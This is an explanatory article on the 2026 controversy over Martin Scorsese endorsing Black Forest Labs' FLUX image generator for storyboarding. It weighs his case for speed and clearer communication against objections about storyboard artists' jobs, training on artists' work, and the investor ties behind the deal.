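# The dispute over Martin Scorsese's endorsement of AI storyboarding

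## What Scorsese endorsed and who objected

In June 2026 the American film director Martin Scorsese endorsed FLUX, a family of image generators from the German company Black Forest Labs, as a tool for making storyboards, the sequences of pictures that plan a scene shot by shot before filming. FLUX produces pictures from written descriptions or from other pictures. On 2 June the company announced that Scorsese had become an adviser and released a video of him working with the software. The next day the director Boots Riley attacked him for the endorsement. On 9 June the Art Directors Guild, the union whose members include Hollywood's storyboard artists, accused him in a public statement of turning his back on the people who had helped make his films.

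Much of the attention came from Scorsese's standing. He was 83 and had directed *Taxi Driver*, *Raging Bull* and *Goodfellas*. He had won the Academy Award for best director for *The Departed*, and was almost as well known for his knowledge of film history as for his films. The New York Times reporter Brooks Barnes, in *Martin Scorsese Joins AI Start-Up Black Forest Labs as Partner and Adviser*, called him "a conscience for modern Hollywood". The film commentator Sean Fennessey (2026), in *Can A.I. Complicate a Filmmaker’s Legacy?*, called him "the high priest of handmade film artistry" and found the news shocking for that reason.

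### Storyboards and the people who draw them

A storyboard is a series of panels, something like a comic strip, with each panel standing for a shot. It shows roughly where the camera is, how much of the actors is in frame and where they stand, often with arrows for movement. The director uses the panels to work out which shots a scene needs and to explain the scene to everyone else. For example, a cinematographer can see what the lighting has to cover, and a production designer can see which walls of a set will be in view and therefore need to be built. Storyboarding is a form of previsualisation, which covers any rough visual version of a scene made before filming, from pencil sketches to 3D animation.

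Some directors draw their own storyboards. Scorsese, in the statement that Black Forest Labs published with its announcement, said he had been creating his own for 70 years. Riley draws stick figures and later pays an artist for something more polished, according to The A.V. Club's *Boots Riley, other artists light up Scorsese for his new AI deal*. Other directors talk a scene through with a storyboard artist, who draws it from the start. Much of the later dispute depends on who would have drawn the storyboards without AI, because generating them may well take work from an artist the director would have hired, but takes work from nobody else if the director would have sketched them himself.

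Storyboard artists work in the art department, which designs how a film looks. The production designer heads the department and decides the overall look. Art directors, illustrators, set designers, graphic artists and scenic painters then turn that look into drawings, models and finished sets. In Hollywood these people belong to the Art Directors Guild, Local 800 of IATSE, the union of stage and film workers. The guild does not represent film directors, who have a separate union, but its name misleads outsiders, as in the NBC News headline *Martin Scorsese’s promotion of AI company called a ‘betrayal’ by directors union*.

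On the Art Directors Guild's *Board* page, its president, Dina Lipton, describes the membership as four crafts: illustrators and matte artists (who make realistic painted backgrounds); set designers and model makers; scenic, title and graphic artists; and art directors and production designers. The illustrators draw the storyboards. The guild lists among their tasks illustrations that "communicate the sequence, action, and composition of a scene", which is close to a definition of a storyboard.

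The illustrators joined the guild fairly late, many of them unwillingly. They once had their own union, Local 790, and the set designers had Local 847. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Art directors guild absorbs two smaller craft unions* (2009), IATSE president Tom Short pushed through a merger of both with the guild shortly before he retired. He argued that one larger union would bargain better and reduce turf fights between the crafts. Members of the two smaller unions intensely disliked the plan.

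In union terms, jurisdiction means the kinds of work that a contract reserves for the people a union represents. Lipton says that protecting jurisdiction is an important part of what the guild does, and the guild used the word in its complaint against Scorsese.

### The company and its software

The user of an image generator types a prompt, which describes the picture wanted or how to change an existing one, and gets an image back within seconds or minutes. Developers first train the software by running it over a very large number of existing pictures, called training images, most of them with captions, until it has captured statistical links between words and visual patterns. To make a new picture, a generator such as FLUX starts from random noise and alters it step by step until it fits the prompt.

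A storyboard character has to stay recognisable from panel to panel, but earlier image generators tended to produce a slightly different person each time. Black Forest Labs has worked on this problem. Robin Rombach, its chief executive, told Lily Mae Lazarus (2026), in *The AI startup that has quietly become one of Europe’s most valuable*, that the company's editing model, FLUX Kontext, was the first that could edit a picture and keep the character consistent. This is a founder's description of his own product. It is also unclear which FLUX model Scorsese used, because the announcement about him gives only the family name.

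Rombach co-founded the company in Freiburg, Germany, in 2024 after working at Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. In late 2025, the company raised $300 million at a valuation of $3.25 billion. The investment firm AMP and Salesforce Ventures led the round, and the chip maker Nvidia and the design-software companies Canva and Figma also invested. *German Start-Up Joins AI Elite*, from Germany's trade and investment agency, GTAI, ranked the company as the country's most valuable AI business.

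Most people who use its models probably do so without knowing it, because companies such as Meta and Canva build them into their own products. According to Lazarus, about half the company's income comes from usage charges and half from licences for large businesses, though the company would not disclose its revenue. It lets anyone download some of its models for non-commercial purposes. Andreas Blattmann, another co-founder, told Lazarus that open source is "a very good way of extending a funnel" towards paying customers.

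Film is one of several markets for Black Forest Labs, which also mentions architects, designers, engineers, animation and robotics in the Scorsese announcement. A famous director was valuable to the company as evidence that demanding professionals could use its product. In an interview that day, quoted in TheWrap's *Boots Riley Dresses Down Martin Scorsese for Endorsing AI Company*, Rombach called Scorsese's involvement "such a great proof point that this works".

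### The announcement of 2 June

On Tuesday 2 June the company put up a web page with Scorsese's statement and the video, and The New York Times ran Barnes's report the same day. The connection had come through BroadLight Capital, a Black Forest Labs investor co-founded by Scorsese's manager, Rick Yorn.

The video shows Scorsese in his New York office, describing a shot he has in mind. FLUX then generates images from his description. The pictures seem to belong to a period film set in snow, according to Dark Horizons' *Art Directors Are Not Happy With Scorsese*. Scorsese also discusses the long travelling shot in *Goodfellas* that follows the gangster Henry Hill through the Copacabana nightclub. The crew had to stage each small incident along the route in detail. *Oscar Directors*, an article on the critic Emanuel Levy's website, quotes him as saying that with a tool like this "you could figure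 it out much much quicker". In his written statement, he also cited speed and the ability to show colleagues what he sees in his head.

Scorsese's endorsement was narrower than it appeared in some headlines. He declined an interview with The New York Times but, as NBC News noted, made clear that he supported AI specifically for storyboarding. He did not recommend generated footage, actors or sets, and an audience would never see the pictures he made in the video.

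It is less clear whether he used FLUX on a real production. In his statement he said only that he had "recently tested this out on a scene". *Oscar Directors* places that scene in an upcoming film. Fennessey names the film as *What Happens at Night*, with Leonardo DiCaprio and Jennifer Lawrence, which was Scorsese's next release. TheWrap's *Martin Scorsese Slammed by Art Directors Guild for AI Support*, published a day before Fennessey's essay, calls the use of the software on that film unclear. This is the safer reading, since neither Scorsese's statement nor the company's page gives a title. The answer would matter to the guild because its members might have been paid to draw the boards for a film in preparation, while a demonstration for a company's video may not have replaced any work.

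Barnes presented the news as a tipping point in Hollywood's acceptance of AI. Other directors had already moved toward accepting it. James Cameron had joined the board of Stability AI in September 2024, although his *Avatar: Fire and Ash* carried a message that no AI was used to make it. Peter Jackson said at the Cannes festival in May 2026 that he did not dislike AI and compared it to a special effect. In the week before the Scorsese announcement, *Rogue One* director Gareth Edwards said at an Amazon event that he wanted to make a film partly with generative AI. The Tribeca Festival in New York had scheduled the premiere of *Dreams of Violets*, a 75-minute docudrama made entirely with generative AI.

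Resistance was also strong. Guillermo del Toro, the director of *Pan's Labyrinth*, had said in May that he would "rather die" than use generative AI in his films. Generating a few storyboard images was a modest use of the technology compared with generating an entire feature, and it might have drawn little comment if the director had been less revered.

### The first reactions

Artists objected within a day. Karla Ortiz, a concept artist who has designed for Marvel's films, accused Scorsese of throwing "every single storyboard artist he's ever worked with under the bus". Samuel Deats, who directed the animated series *Castlevania*, wrote that no director needed AI "built on the stolen work of millions of artists" to storyboard a vision. The A.V. Club, which reported both remarks, joked that if Scorsese had really been drawing his own storyboards for seven decades, the software had put at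 least one Martin Scorsese out of a job. Ortiz was defending colleagues, and Deats was objecting to how developers had built the software. The guild made both complaints a week later.

Riley's posts of Wednesday 3 June spread most widely. Riley, who made *Sorry to Bother You* and had a new film, *I Love Boosters*, in cinemas, guessed, without offering evidence, that the company had paid Scorsese a great deal of money. Unlike most of the other critics, he distinguished between using the software and promoting it. He wrote that he would have done no more than sneer privately if Scorsese had used it in private, but he was angry that a famous director had lent his name to a campaign to move the industry towards it.

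### The guild's statement of 9 June

The guild published its reply on social media under the title "Mr. Scorsese, The Business Is Not in FLUX". NBC News says it appeared on Wednesday, but TheWrap says Tuesday, and ComingSoon's *Martin Scorsese’s AI Support Draws Pushback From Art Directors Guild* gives 9 June, which was a Tuesday. The Playlist's *Art Directors Guild Blasts Martin Scorsese For Embracing Job-Killing Generative AI* includes the full text. Its writer believed that no other Hollywood union had yet commented on the dispute.

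In two paragraphs the guild made three claims:

- Scorsese is using FLUX to do jobs that are "rightfully the jurisdiction" of the guild's artists and designers.
- Software of this kind can produce such pictures only because its makers fed it large amounts of copyrighted work, "likely stolen" from the guild's members and other artists.
- The idea that generative AI can imitate or outshine what these artists contribute is "a betrayal of the collaborative nature of cinema".

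The guild did not name a film on which an artist had lost a job because of FLUX, make a specific demand of Scorsese, or announce a grievance, the formal complaint a union files when it believes an employer has broken the contract. Unions in disputes often do these things. The statement reads as a public rebuke aimed as much at other directors and producers as at Scorsese. It also doesn't mention that Scorsese had said he wanted to share the pictures with his production designer, among others, for them to build on. Production designers are guild members.

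Scorsese's representatives did not immediately respond to requests for comment from TheWrap or NBC News. Opinions varied more outside the unions. Fennessey, writing on 10 June, expressed "frustrated ambivalence". He wished nobody had invented the technology, but recalled saying in early 2025, when critics attacked *The Brutalist* for using AI, that anyone who rejected every film made with any AI would soon find new features almost impossible to enjoy.

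### The private call and the months after it

Within the next three weeks, Scorsese's team tried to make peace by arranging a private phone call with Lipton, according to the gossip column Page Six. His representatives reportedly told her that he had long been on good terms with the people who work behind the camera and did not mean to belittle their work. The talks then stalled, and a planned follow-up meeting did not take place. People connected with the union reportedly said that his choice of example had caused the most anger, because storyboarding is among the jobs they most fear losing to generative AI.

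This account deserves some caution because it is third-hand. *Martin Scorsese pod ostrzałem po słowach o AI* (Jakub Piwoński, 2026), a Polish news item of 2 July, relays Page Six by way of the film site World of Reel. Piwoński names no one on the call except Lipton, and it is not clear whether Scorsese took part. The outline is plausible, but Piwoński doesn't give the reasons for the breakdown or say what either side had offered.

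Neither Scorsese nor the guild is known to have publicly confirmed the call, or to have made any further statement between July and early December 2026. Their published positions therefore remain those of 2 and 9 June.

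## Scorsese's case for AI storyboards

Scorsese made his case in a short written statement and in remarks scattered through the video of 2 June. He did not lay it out as a formal argument, but his remarks fit together in five steps:

1. A director imagines a scene as pictures that other people cannot see. In the video, as ThePrint's *Martin Scorsese just used AI for storyboarding new film* (2026) quotes him, he complained that no one on the set "knows what the picture in your head is".
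2. Words convey those pictures badly, because "there are some things you have to see and feel".
3. FLUX turns the idea into an image he can share at once, which lets him work faster "without sacrificing quality or craft".
4. Time spent in pre-production, the planning stage before filming, costs money.
5. A production that plans faster therefore saves time and money, with "less wear and tear on the crew".

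The argument begins with a claim about communication and ends with a claim about cost, and the two need separate support. A picture could explain a scene perfectly without saving anyone work if, for example, the director used the spare time to ask for twenty more versions.

Other filmmakers also report the communication problem. Wei, Xu and colleagues (2025) interviewed a director and a cinematographer, each with more than ten years' experience, before designing CineVision, a storyboarding program. Both said that verbal descriptions and hand-drawn sketches often caused misunderstandings between departments and long rounds of checking. Two interviews are limited evidence, but the fact that filmmakers use storyboards at all suggests that words alone are not enough.

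Scorsese's example was the Copacabana shot in *Goodfellas*. In one unbroken take, the camera follows Henry Hill and his date through the nightclub's back entrance, along corridors and through the kitchen, to a table that waiters set up for them near the stage. Scorsese said in ShortList's *Martin Scorsese discusses his greatest scene* (2015) that the way the club treated Hill was meant to show his status. Each small encounter along the way therefore has to happen just as the camera arrives. "That's something you can't really describe, you gotta see it," he said in the video, according to Far Out's *From auteur to AI shill*, and he agreed heartily when a company employee wished the software had existed at the time.

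This example supports his point about words better than his point about the software. A still image could have shown the crew how the kitchen should look, or how close the camera should be to Hill at a given moment, but not whether a waiter would clear a doorway in time. The crew would have needed a rehearsal or a moving plan, such as a 3D animation, to see that.

According to *Oscar Directors*, Scorsese made the "wear and tear" remark while discussing how he staged the Copacabana shot. He seems to have been thinking of saving a crew time working things out on set, not of saving an artist hours of drawing.

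### What happened in the demonstration

Scorsese described a place and a person for the demonstration. It used FLUX.2, a model that generates and edits images, according to No Film School's *Martin Scorsese Embraces AI?*.

Scorsese began by describing the setting, a "gnarled, old, almost medieval town" in the Caucasus, as quoted in TheWrap's *Martin Scorsese Endorses AI Pre-Viz Software*. The company's team entered the prompts, according to PetaPixel's *Director Martin Scorsese Joins AI Image Startup Black Forest Labs*. FLUX returned a still image of a wintry town. Sances (2026) says in *Scorsese Embraces AI Storyboarding But Guilds Call It ‘Betrayal’ of Human Craft* that the street scene took seconds. Scorsese also dictated a description of a haggard Eastern European cab driver, and TheWrap reports that the result matched it.

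Neither TheWrap nor PetaPixel mentions a picture that Scorsese rejected or sent back for changes, and a company editing its own promotional video has little reason to include the failures. In ordinary use, much of the work would be revising images. The director might want a narrower street, less snow or an older driver, and someone would type each change and run the software again. The time needed to generate one image is therefore a poor guide to the time needed to get one the director accepts.

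Far Out objected that the demonstration undercuts the argument. If words cannot convey a picture, then neither can a text prompt. Far Out called prompting "exactly the same process" as working with a storyboard artist, but without the artist's imagination.

The objection is right about the input. In the video, somebody still listened to Scorsese and turned his words into a picture, although this person worked for a software company instead of an art department. But the objection leaves out revision. Once a picture is on the screen, the director can point at it and say what is wrong, which is far easier than describing everything correctly in advance. An artist sketching at the same table also makes this possible, but the software can produce a detailed picture for each round in the time the artist would need for a rough one. FLUX can also work from an existing picture, so a director could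 give it his own sketch and depend less on words, but the reports of the video do not describe Scorsese doing this.

The demonstration's pictures of a town and a driver were also closer to concept art than to a storyboard. Concept art sets the look of a place or character before anyone plans the shots. A storyboard would show the taxi entering the street, then perhaps the driver's face, then the passengers looking out, each from a chosen camera position.

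### From a pencil sketch to a finished board

Scorsese has planned films on paper since childhood. Flashbak's *An 11-Year-Old Martin Scorsese Draws Storyboards For The Eternal City (1953)* shows boards he drew at 11 for an imaginary film. His professional boards stayed simple. In *Storyboards*, an interview recorded in 2004, the cinematographer Michael Chapman called the ones for *Taxi Driver* "diagrams of energy" and described them as stick figures and arrows, with notes on how the camera should move.

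Chapman loathed most storyboards and thought that carefully drawn ones sapped energy from the shoot. He made an exception for Scorsese, the only person he had ever seen "whose storyboards made sense". Chapman's praise weakens Scorsese's claim that he has always struggled to show people what is in his head.

The likely explanation is that different departments need different information. Chapman had to know where the camera went, which an arrow shows well. A production designer has to know how wide the street is, what the houses are made of and how far up the walls the snow lies, and a stick figure shows none of this. In his statement, Scorsese names the production designer first among the people he wants to reach.

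A director's rough sketch mostly conveys framing (how much of the actor or the room is in the shot) and movement. It may include a written note about the lens, and it usually leaves out the set. It can also be partly a note to himself, reminding him of an idea that a colleague looking at the sketch never had. Scorsese said in a passage reprinted in Open Culture's *Revisit Martin Scorsese’s Hand-Drawn Storyboards for Taxi Driver* (2013) that pencil boards lose something when photocopied, and that he goes back to the originals to "conjure up the idea I had" while drawing them.

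An illustrator's finished board shows much more detail than a sketch. The figures have the right proportions, the light has a clear source, and the costumes and architecture suit the period. The perspective can match a particular lens, since a wide lens makes a street look deeper and a long lens makes its far end seem closer. If the set designers have already drawn plans, the illustrator can work from them so that the panel matches the set the carpenters will build. A finished board takes longer than a sketch, and the illustrator usually has to ask the director questions along the way.

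A generated image has at least as much surface detail as the finished board, but possibly nobody chose that detail. Scorsese's description of the town, at least as quoted, did not specify the roofs, the shop signs or the width of the road, so the generator filled them in from patterns learned from its training images. A production designer cannot tell which parts Scorsese wants and which the generator happened to add unless he explains. If a user prompts for a wide lens, the picture will probably look as if someone used one, but an ordinary image generator does not calculate the view from a measured set. Like any still, the picture shows movement only if someone adds arrows or makes a series.

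Govaere also argues in *Scorsese Made the AI Debate Serious* that a rough storyboard "carries its incompleteness honestly", while a polished frame can look like a decision before anyone has thought it through. Chapman made a similar complaint about careful drawings long before image generators existed, so the risk is not unique to AI. But image generators make it more common, because a polished picture no longer takes longer to produce than a rough one.

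Even good storyboards leave much undecided. Chapman recalled that he and Scorsese did not storyboard every shot of *Taxi Driver* and came up with the famous zoom into a fizzing glass of water while shooting. Scorsese has called his storyboards "the point where I begin".

### Keeping the town the same from panel to panel

Suppose Scorsese likes the first picture of the town and wants the reverse angle, looking back from the far end of the street. An illustrator remembers which side the church was on, but a basic image generator has no record of the town's layout, so it produces another plausible street, perhaps with a different church. Places change between panels just as characters do, and this inconsistency is probably the most important technical obstacle to using generated pictures as storyboards.

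For example, Wei and colleagues entered the prompt "a man in a denim jacket at dusk" three times into a standard image generator and got three different shades of jacket and three different skylines. This would not matter for a single picture, but in a storyboard the crew might wonder whether the man had changed his clothes.

Their program, CineVision, tries to reduce the drift in several ways. The director enters a description and picks the time of day, location and number of characters from menus. The program then looks for matching shots in a database of existing films and uses them as a guide to composition. After that, an image generator redraws the shot with the lighting, faces and costumes the director has chosen. Wei and colleagues had trained the generator further on 1,000 film stills for lighting and 2,000 for characters and costumes. (One of the program's features imitates the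 styles of famous directors, Scorsese among them.)

They then ran a laboratory study with 24 participants, comparing CineVision with two other ways of making a storyboard: manual sketching combined with photo editing, and an ordinary image generator driven by a single long prompt. Participants finished tasks faster with CineVision than with either alternative and rated it more usable. They also reported less physical effort and less time pressure.

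This is the most direct support for Scorsese's claim about speed, but it applies to a specialised program. CineVision beat plain prompting, among other methods, and plain prompting is closer to what the company's staff did in the video. The study took place in a laboratory, where nobody had to build the set or film the result. Even with its extra controls, CineVision skips reference shots with more than six visible people, because crowded frames made later changes to lighting and style unreliable. The Copacabana, full of waiters, cooks and guests, would be a difficult case. Wei and colleagues describe their gain in continuity as incremental and do not guarantee it.

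*StoryEnsemble* (2025), which includes interviews with app and website designers, found the same weakness. These designers use storyboards to show how a customer might use a product. One who made his with ChatGPT's image tool found it easier to explain ideas to clients but had trouble keeping the frames consistent. Their storyboards don't have to account for lenses or sets, so consistency is unlikely to be easier to achieve in film.

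Some AI filmmakers have turned to 3D models, which keep their shape when the camera moves around them. *Generative AI for Film Creation* (2025) followed entrants in the MIT AI Film Hack, an annual event for making short films with AI. The organisers added a category for 3D generation in 2024, partly because it could help with consistency. The share of entries using AI-generated 3D objects rose from none in 2023 to 20.9% in 2024 and 23.7% in 2025, when every entry used generated video. Even among these enthusiasts, who are hardly typical of the industry, most did not use AI-generated 3D models.

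These results may make the problem look worse than it now is. CineVision runs on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model from 2022, while FLUX.2 belongs to a later generation that can edit a picture instead of starting afresh. Rombach's claim that his company's editing models keep a character recognisable is plausible, but the video is a weak test of it, because one picture of a town and one description of a driver do not require anything to stay the same over a long sequence.

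### Who gains the time

Whether FLUX is faster than drawing by hand depends on how detailed the drawing is. Youngs reports in *Martin Scorsese gets backlash after endorsing 'creatively freeing' AI* that Samuel Deats, the animation director who criticised Scorsese in the first days of the dispute, said it took him "literally seconds" to storyboard a shot. This is believable for a trained artist making a rough panel, and Scorsese's stick figures cannot have taken long either. The software saves a lot of time only when the alternative is a detailed board, so it mainly saves an illustrator's time, or the time a director would spend waiting for the illustrator.

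A detailed picture can also be useful outside the crew. *PrevizWhiz* (2026) presents a program that uses rough 3D scenes and video clips to guide AI-generated previsualisation. One filmmaker interviewed for the paper thought polished AI previews would look more professional and probably do better in grant applications than conventional ones, which leave the reader to imagine a film while looking at "3D dolls". Most participants saw the technology as an aid to how they already worked.

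But another participant held back from using AI for previsualisation, fearing that clients might cut the film's budget to match if they learned that one or two people could do the job with AI. A participant used to larger teams had similar worries. These fears, expressed in interviews, do not establish that any client has made such a cut, but they expose a gap between the last two steps of Scorsese's argument. Faster planning saves a production time, but someone then decides how to use it. A director with Scorsese's influence may be able to use it for longer preparation or shorter days for the crew, while on another film the producer may schedule fewer weeks.

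AI could also produce cheap storyboards for projects where nobody would have paid an artist to draw them. Freelance designers in the *StoryEnsemble* interviews said their clients avoided asking for storyboards because of the cost. A low-budget film, unlike Scorsese's, might go without them for the same reason, and there the software would add a useful plan without replacing a paid artist.

### The precedents of *Hugo* and *The Irishman*

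In his statement, Scorsese grouped FLUX with two earlier technologies he had used, 3D for *Hugo* (2011) and digital de-aging for *The Irishman* (2019). He described cinema as a young medium, about 125 years old, and said "we have to be open to how it can evolve".

Scorsese's endorsement was less of a reversal than some of his admirers thought, because he had been saying similar things for some time. Gizmodo's *Martin Scorsese Feels the Power of the Dark Side* collects several examples, including his advice at the Taormina festival in 2025: "Whatever new tool comes along, learn to use it". He added that the result had to be human. At Berlin the year before, he had urged filmmakers to control technology and not become its slaves.

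However, the two films count against Scorsese's case as evidence of how new tools affect a crew. He shot *Hugo* in 3D with paired cameras, one for each eye. Filming this way adds work for a stereographer, a specialist who sets the distance and angle between the two views, and gives the camera crew more equipment to align.

*The Irishman* needed even more extra labour. Its cinematographer, Rodrigo Prieto, used a custom camera rig nicknamed the "three-headed monster", according to Fortune (2020). The outer two cameras recorded more information about the actors' faces, which visual-effects artists later used to make Robert De Niro, Al Pacino and Joe Pesci look decades younger. De-aging may have taken work from some people too, since Scorsese could have cast younger actors for the early scenes or relied more on make-up. But nobody chose it to save money. In *Martin Scorsese Is Embracing AI (For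 Storyboarding)*, Ruimy (2026) guessed that Scorsese must be wondering how much cheaper the process would have been with AI.

In both films, audiences saw the results of the new technology on screen, and specialists did extra work to produce them. Audiences don't see storyboards, and the appeal of using AI for them is that it makes an existing task faster. The two films show that Scorsese is sincere about trying new tools, but they give no reason to expect that AI storyboarding will be as good for the crew's employment as the earlier tools were.

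### Whether he used it on *What Happens at Night*

Scorsese did not name the film whose scene he had tested, but several writers did. Blistein wrote in *Absolute Cinema?* that the video shows him storyboarding *What Happens at Night*, and Ruimy wrote that he had already used the software while preparing the film. Gizmodo's writer qualified the claim with "apparently". ThePrint reported Scorsese as saying that he had used the software during the production of his upcoming film, but the text that Black Forest Labs published contains no such sentence.

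Blistein, Ruimy and Gizmodo all worked from the same New York Times article, so the number of reports adds little evidence. The pictures are better evidence. The film follows a couple who travel to a small European town to adopt a baby, and Stenzel (2026), in *Martin Scorsese endorses AI in filmmaking*, noticed that the wintry town in the video resembled the first image released from the film. The dates also fit, since Scorsese joined the company as a partner in 2025, according to PetaPixel, well before the public announcement.

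The resemblance may have another explanation, because Stenzel reports that the film was already shooting on 2 June. If Scorsese recorded the video after his production designer had settled the look of the town, he may have been describing that design. In that case, FLUX would have helped with the publicity and contributed nothing to the film. The company has not said when it recorded the session.

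Scorsese probably tried the software on at least one scene from *What Happens at Night*, but how much further he went is unknown. Mouriquand (2026), in *R-AI-ging Bull*, found very little information about the extent of the partnership. Neither Scorsese nor the company has said whether the film's designers received the test images, or whether an illustrator also drew boards for the same scene.

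## The difference between using a tool and promoting it

Riley's main complaint is that Scorsese promoted FLUX, however much of *What Happens at Night* he planned with it. TheWrap quotes Riley as writing that his "vitriol is not about him using it", and that he objected to Scorsese using his prestige to "push the industry toward it". A director who tries a program in his office affects his own film, but if he appears in the maker's publicity, he may also affect what other directors and producers do on theirs.

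Riley also claimed that the company had probably paid Scorsese's family a great deal, that it needed him, and that a trillion dollars of spending on generative AI had not changed film. These claims fit together, since a technology that filmmakers had already accepted would hardly need a revered director to recommend it. The evidence for them is uneven, but his complaint about promotion does not depend on all three being true.

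### Private use, endorsement and paid advice

In private use, a director plans a film with the software without advertising that he does so. The crew may well see the pictures, but the software company gets only its usual fee. In a public endorsement, the director recommends the product under his own name, whether or not anyone pays him. Paid advice is help that the company buys with money or shares. It could consist entirely of private notes on, say, how directors think about lenses.

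Scorsese gave a public endorsement. Black Forest Labs put his statement on a web page with the two-minute video and a link to its sales team. The company also wrote that he was "helping us shape visual intelligence as an advisor", but did not describe his duties or say whether it pays him.

Riley objects to Scorsese's endorsement of the software. His objection would apply to advice only if the advice helped sell the product, and it does not apply to private use. He also argued that the software is unnecessary, which is a much milder criticism than saying it is wrong to use it. He posted his own stick-figure storyboards to show that they are good enough, and The A.V. Club quotes his conclusion that nobody has to use AI for this.

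By contrast, Samuel Deats's complaint that developers built the software on stolen work applies to all three. If the complaint is right, a director who uses FLUX without promoting it still benefits from the theft, and an adviser who improves it makes the stolen work more valuable.

It is harder to tell whether Karla Ortiz's charge that Scorsese had thrown storyboard artists under the bus concerns his use of the tool or his promotion of it. Ruimy (2026), in *Boots Riley on Martin Scorsese’s AI Embrace*, replied that Scorsese has always made his own boards and rarely hired anyone else, so nobody had directly lost a job. This is a good defence of what Scorsese does on his own films, but it doesn't cover a director who has always hired an artist and stops after watching the video.

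The guild conflated using the software with promoting it. According to California Globe, it charged that Scorsese's endorsement "circumvents the input" of its members. But a production bypasses its art department only when it uses the software in place of the department's work, which an endorsement alone does not do. The people connected with the union whose views Piwoński relays were angriest that Scorsese had picked storyboards as his example. That is a complaint about publicity, because they would have had no example to object to if he had made the same pictures privately.

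### Who had money in the company

Riley introduced his claim about payment with the words "My guess", but The Playlist's *Boots Riley Excoriates Martin Scorsese On Social Media* states as fact, without a source, that Scorsese "got paid to do so". Neither Scorsese nor the company has disclosed a fee.

Much more is public about who brought them together. *Oscar Directors* reports that Michael Ovitz, a co-founder of the talent agency CAA, helped seal the agreement, along with Rick Yorn, the manager whose firm BroadLight Capital made the introduction. Ovitz also discusses the software with Scorsese and Rombach in the promotional video, according to Westfield's *Martin Scorsese is betting on AI to transform storyboarding process*.

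Both men's interests in the company predate the announcement. Latham & Watkins (2024), the law firm that represented Black Forest Labs, named Ovitz among the individual investors in the company's $31 million seed round, a start-up's first large fundraising, in August 2024. In its notice of the $300 million round, Latham & Watkins (2025) listed BroadLight, Yorn's firm, among the existing backers, so the firm had a stake by December 2025, the year Scorsese signed on.

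Yorn therefore had an interest in both sides of the deal. As Scorsese's manager, he would ordinarily advise Scorsese on whether a deal was good for his career. As an investor, he stood to gain if the deal made Black Forest Labs more valuable. Managers also normally take a percentage of what their clients earn, so Yorn might have received a share of any fee paid to Scorsese. This was not improper if Scorsese knew about it, and he presumably did, since his own spokesperson described the connection. But Yorn's interest could explain the endorsement even if Scorsese himself was not greedy.

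Recruiting a famous name also fits how BroadLight presents its services. The Milken Institute's *Kevin Yorn*, a profile of Rick's brother and fellow co-founder, says that he uses his network for the "strategic marketing" of companies in the firm's portfolio. Black Forest Labs is one of them. The profile does not mention Scorsese, so it is evidence only of BroadLight's general approach.

Reports differ on whether Scorsese invested his own money. Blistein wrote of his "backing" of Black Forest Labs and The Playlist of his "investment" in it, while the company calls him only an adviser. Barnes called him a "partner and adviser". "Backing" can mean support without money, and The Playlist may have used "investment" loosely, because it gives no amount or date.

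The labels could also all be accurate. *The Deal That Wasn't*, an article by the law firm Ropes & Gray prompted by dealings between Disney and OpenAI, describes hybrid deals in which an investor buys shares and signs a commercial agreement at the same time, for example to provide services. Someone with such a deal would be both an investor and a partner. Without seeing the contract, one can safely say only that Scorsese is an adviser who publicly recommends the product.

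Riley also wrote that "they throw tens of millions left&right", apparently meaning AI companies in general. For Black Forest Labs, a $20 million cash payment would have used a fifteenth of its $300 million funding round. Start-ups often pay advisers in shares instead, and at the company's $3.25 billion valuation, $20 million in shares would have been about 0.6% of the business. The company could therefore have afforded a large payment, but nothing public suggests that it made one.

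Riley guessed that Scorsese wanted an income for his family and expected AI to "fall on its face anyway", but someone who expected this would want cash, since shares in a failed AI company would be worth little.

### Whether payment would make him insincere

The Playlist doubted that money explained the endorsement and asked when Scorsese had ever put money ahead of artistic integrity. His earlier promotional work makes that question less decisive. He has directed commercials, including one for a Chanel fragrance, and in 2015 he made *The Audition*, a short film promoting casinos. Few people concluded from these that he had stopped caring about cinema.

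Scorsese, who has sketched storyboards for 70 years, could honestly like a program that turns his descriptions into detailed pictures and still accept money for saying so. His earlier remarks in favour of learning new tools make it plausible that he does like it. Riley guessed that Scorsese had been paid, but wrote that he thought even less of him if that guess was wrong.

Whether Scorsese was paid matters to other directors deciding if the software is any good. If he risked his reputation without being paid, his praise is fairly strong evidence that he found FLUX useful. A large fee would weaken that evidence because it could also explain the praise. While the terms remain private, other directors can't tell how far to discount what he said.

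### Whether the company needed him

Black Forest Labs did not need Scorsese to stay in business. The Ukrainian news item *Мартін Скорсезе стає найновішим голосом для ШІ* (Сизов, 2026) describes a company of 70 people that already supplied Adobe, Microsoft, Canva and Meta. Citing Wired, it adds that the company had recently turned down a partnership with Elon Musk's xAI.

None of those customers could supply the "proof point" for film that Rombach saw in Scorsese's involvement. His involvement proved little, since it showed only that one director liked some pictures he got with the company's staff operating the product. But that could be enough for a sales team, which only needs to persuade the next customer that the product is worth trying.

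Scorsese was especially useful for promoting AI because he was an unlikely supporter. Ruimy called him the most prominent and most respected filmmaker to have publicly endorsed generative AI. Westfield recalls that in 2019 Scorsese compared Marvel's films to theme parks and said they were not cinema. Colleagues learn little when a director famous for technical novelty recommends new software, but a traditionalist's recommendation is more likely to persuade people who share his doubts.

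The best-known evidence on how much respected colleagues influence the adoption of something new comes from medicine. In the 1950s the sociologists James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel studied how doctors in four Midwestern cities began prescribing tetracycline, then a new antibiotic. Doctors with many ties to their colleagues adopted it sooner, which suggested that they were persuading one another. But when Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien reanalysed the data in 2001 and accounted for the drug companies' advertising, the apparent influence of colleagues disappeared.

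This is a reason to be cautious about Riley's claim. If more directors start using AI storyboarding after June 2026, many may do so because the software has improved, become cheaper, or been pitched to them by a salesperson. In Scorsese's case, the effect of a colleague's opinion is even harder to separate from the effect of advertising, because the same two-minute video was both. Doctors could also see how their own patients responded to a drug, whereas a director watching the video sees only the images the company chose to include.

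Black Forest Labs has not published figures for filmmakers' use of FLUX before and after the announcement, which would be the most obvious evidence of an effect. The effect on news coverage is easier to see. Within a week, writers were citing the endorsement as evidence of the trend toward AI in filmmaking that it was meant to encourage. Barnes and others treated the announcement as a turning point. Boykey Sidley (2026), in *Crossed Wires*, cited Scorsese's adoption of the tool, together with the AI-generated feature at Tribeca, as evidence that AI was reshaping filmmaking. Сизов took it as another sign that Hollywood's resistance was softening.

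This coverage supports Riley's worry better than anything known about the company's finances does. A producer who reads that Hollywood has reached a tipping point may feel some pressure to follow. But the same publicity drew the guild's rebuke, and producers who read about the rebuke learned that using the software openly could antagonise an art department. It isn't clear which message had the greater effect.

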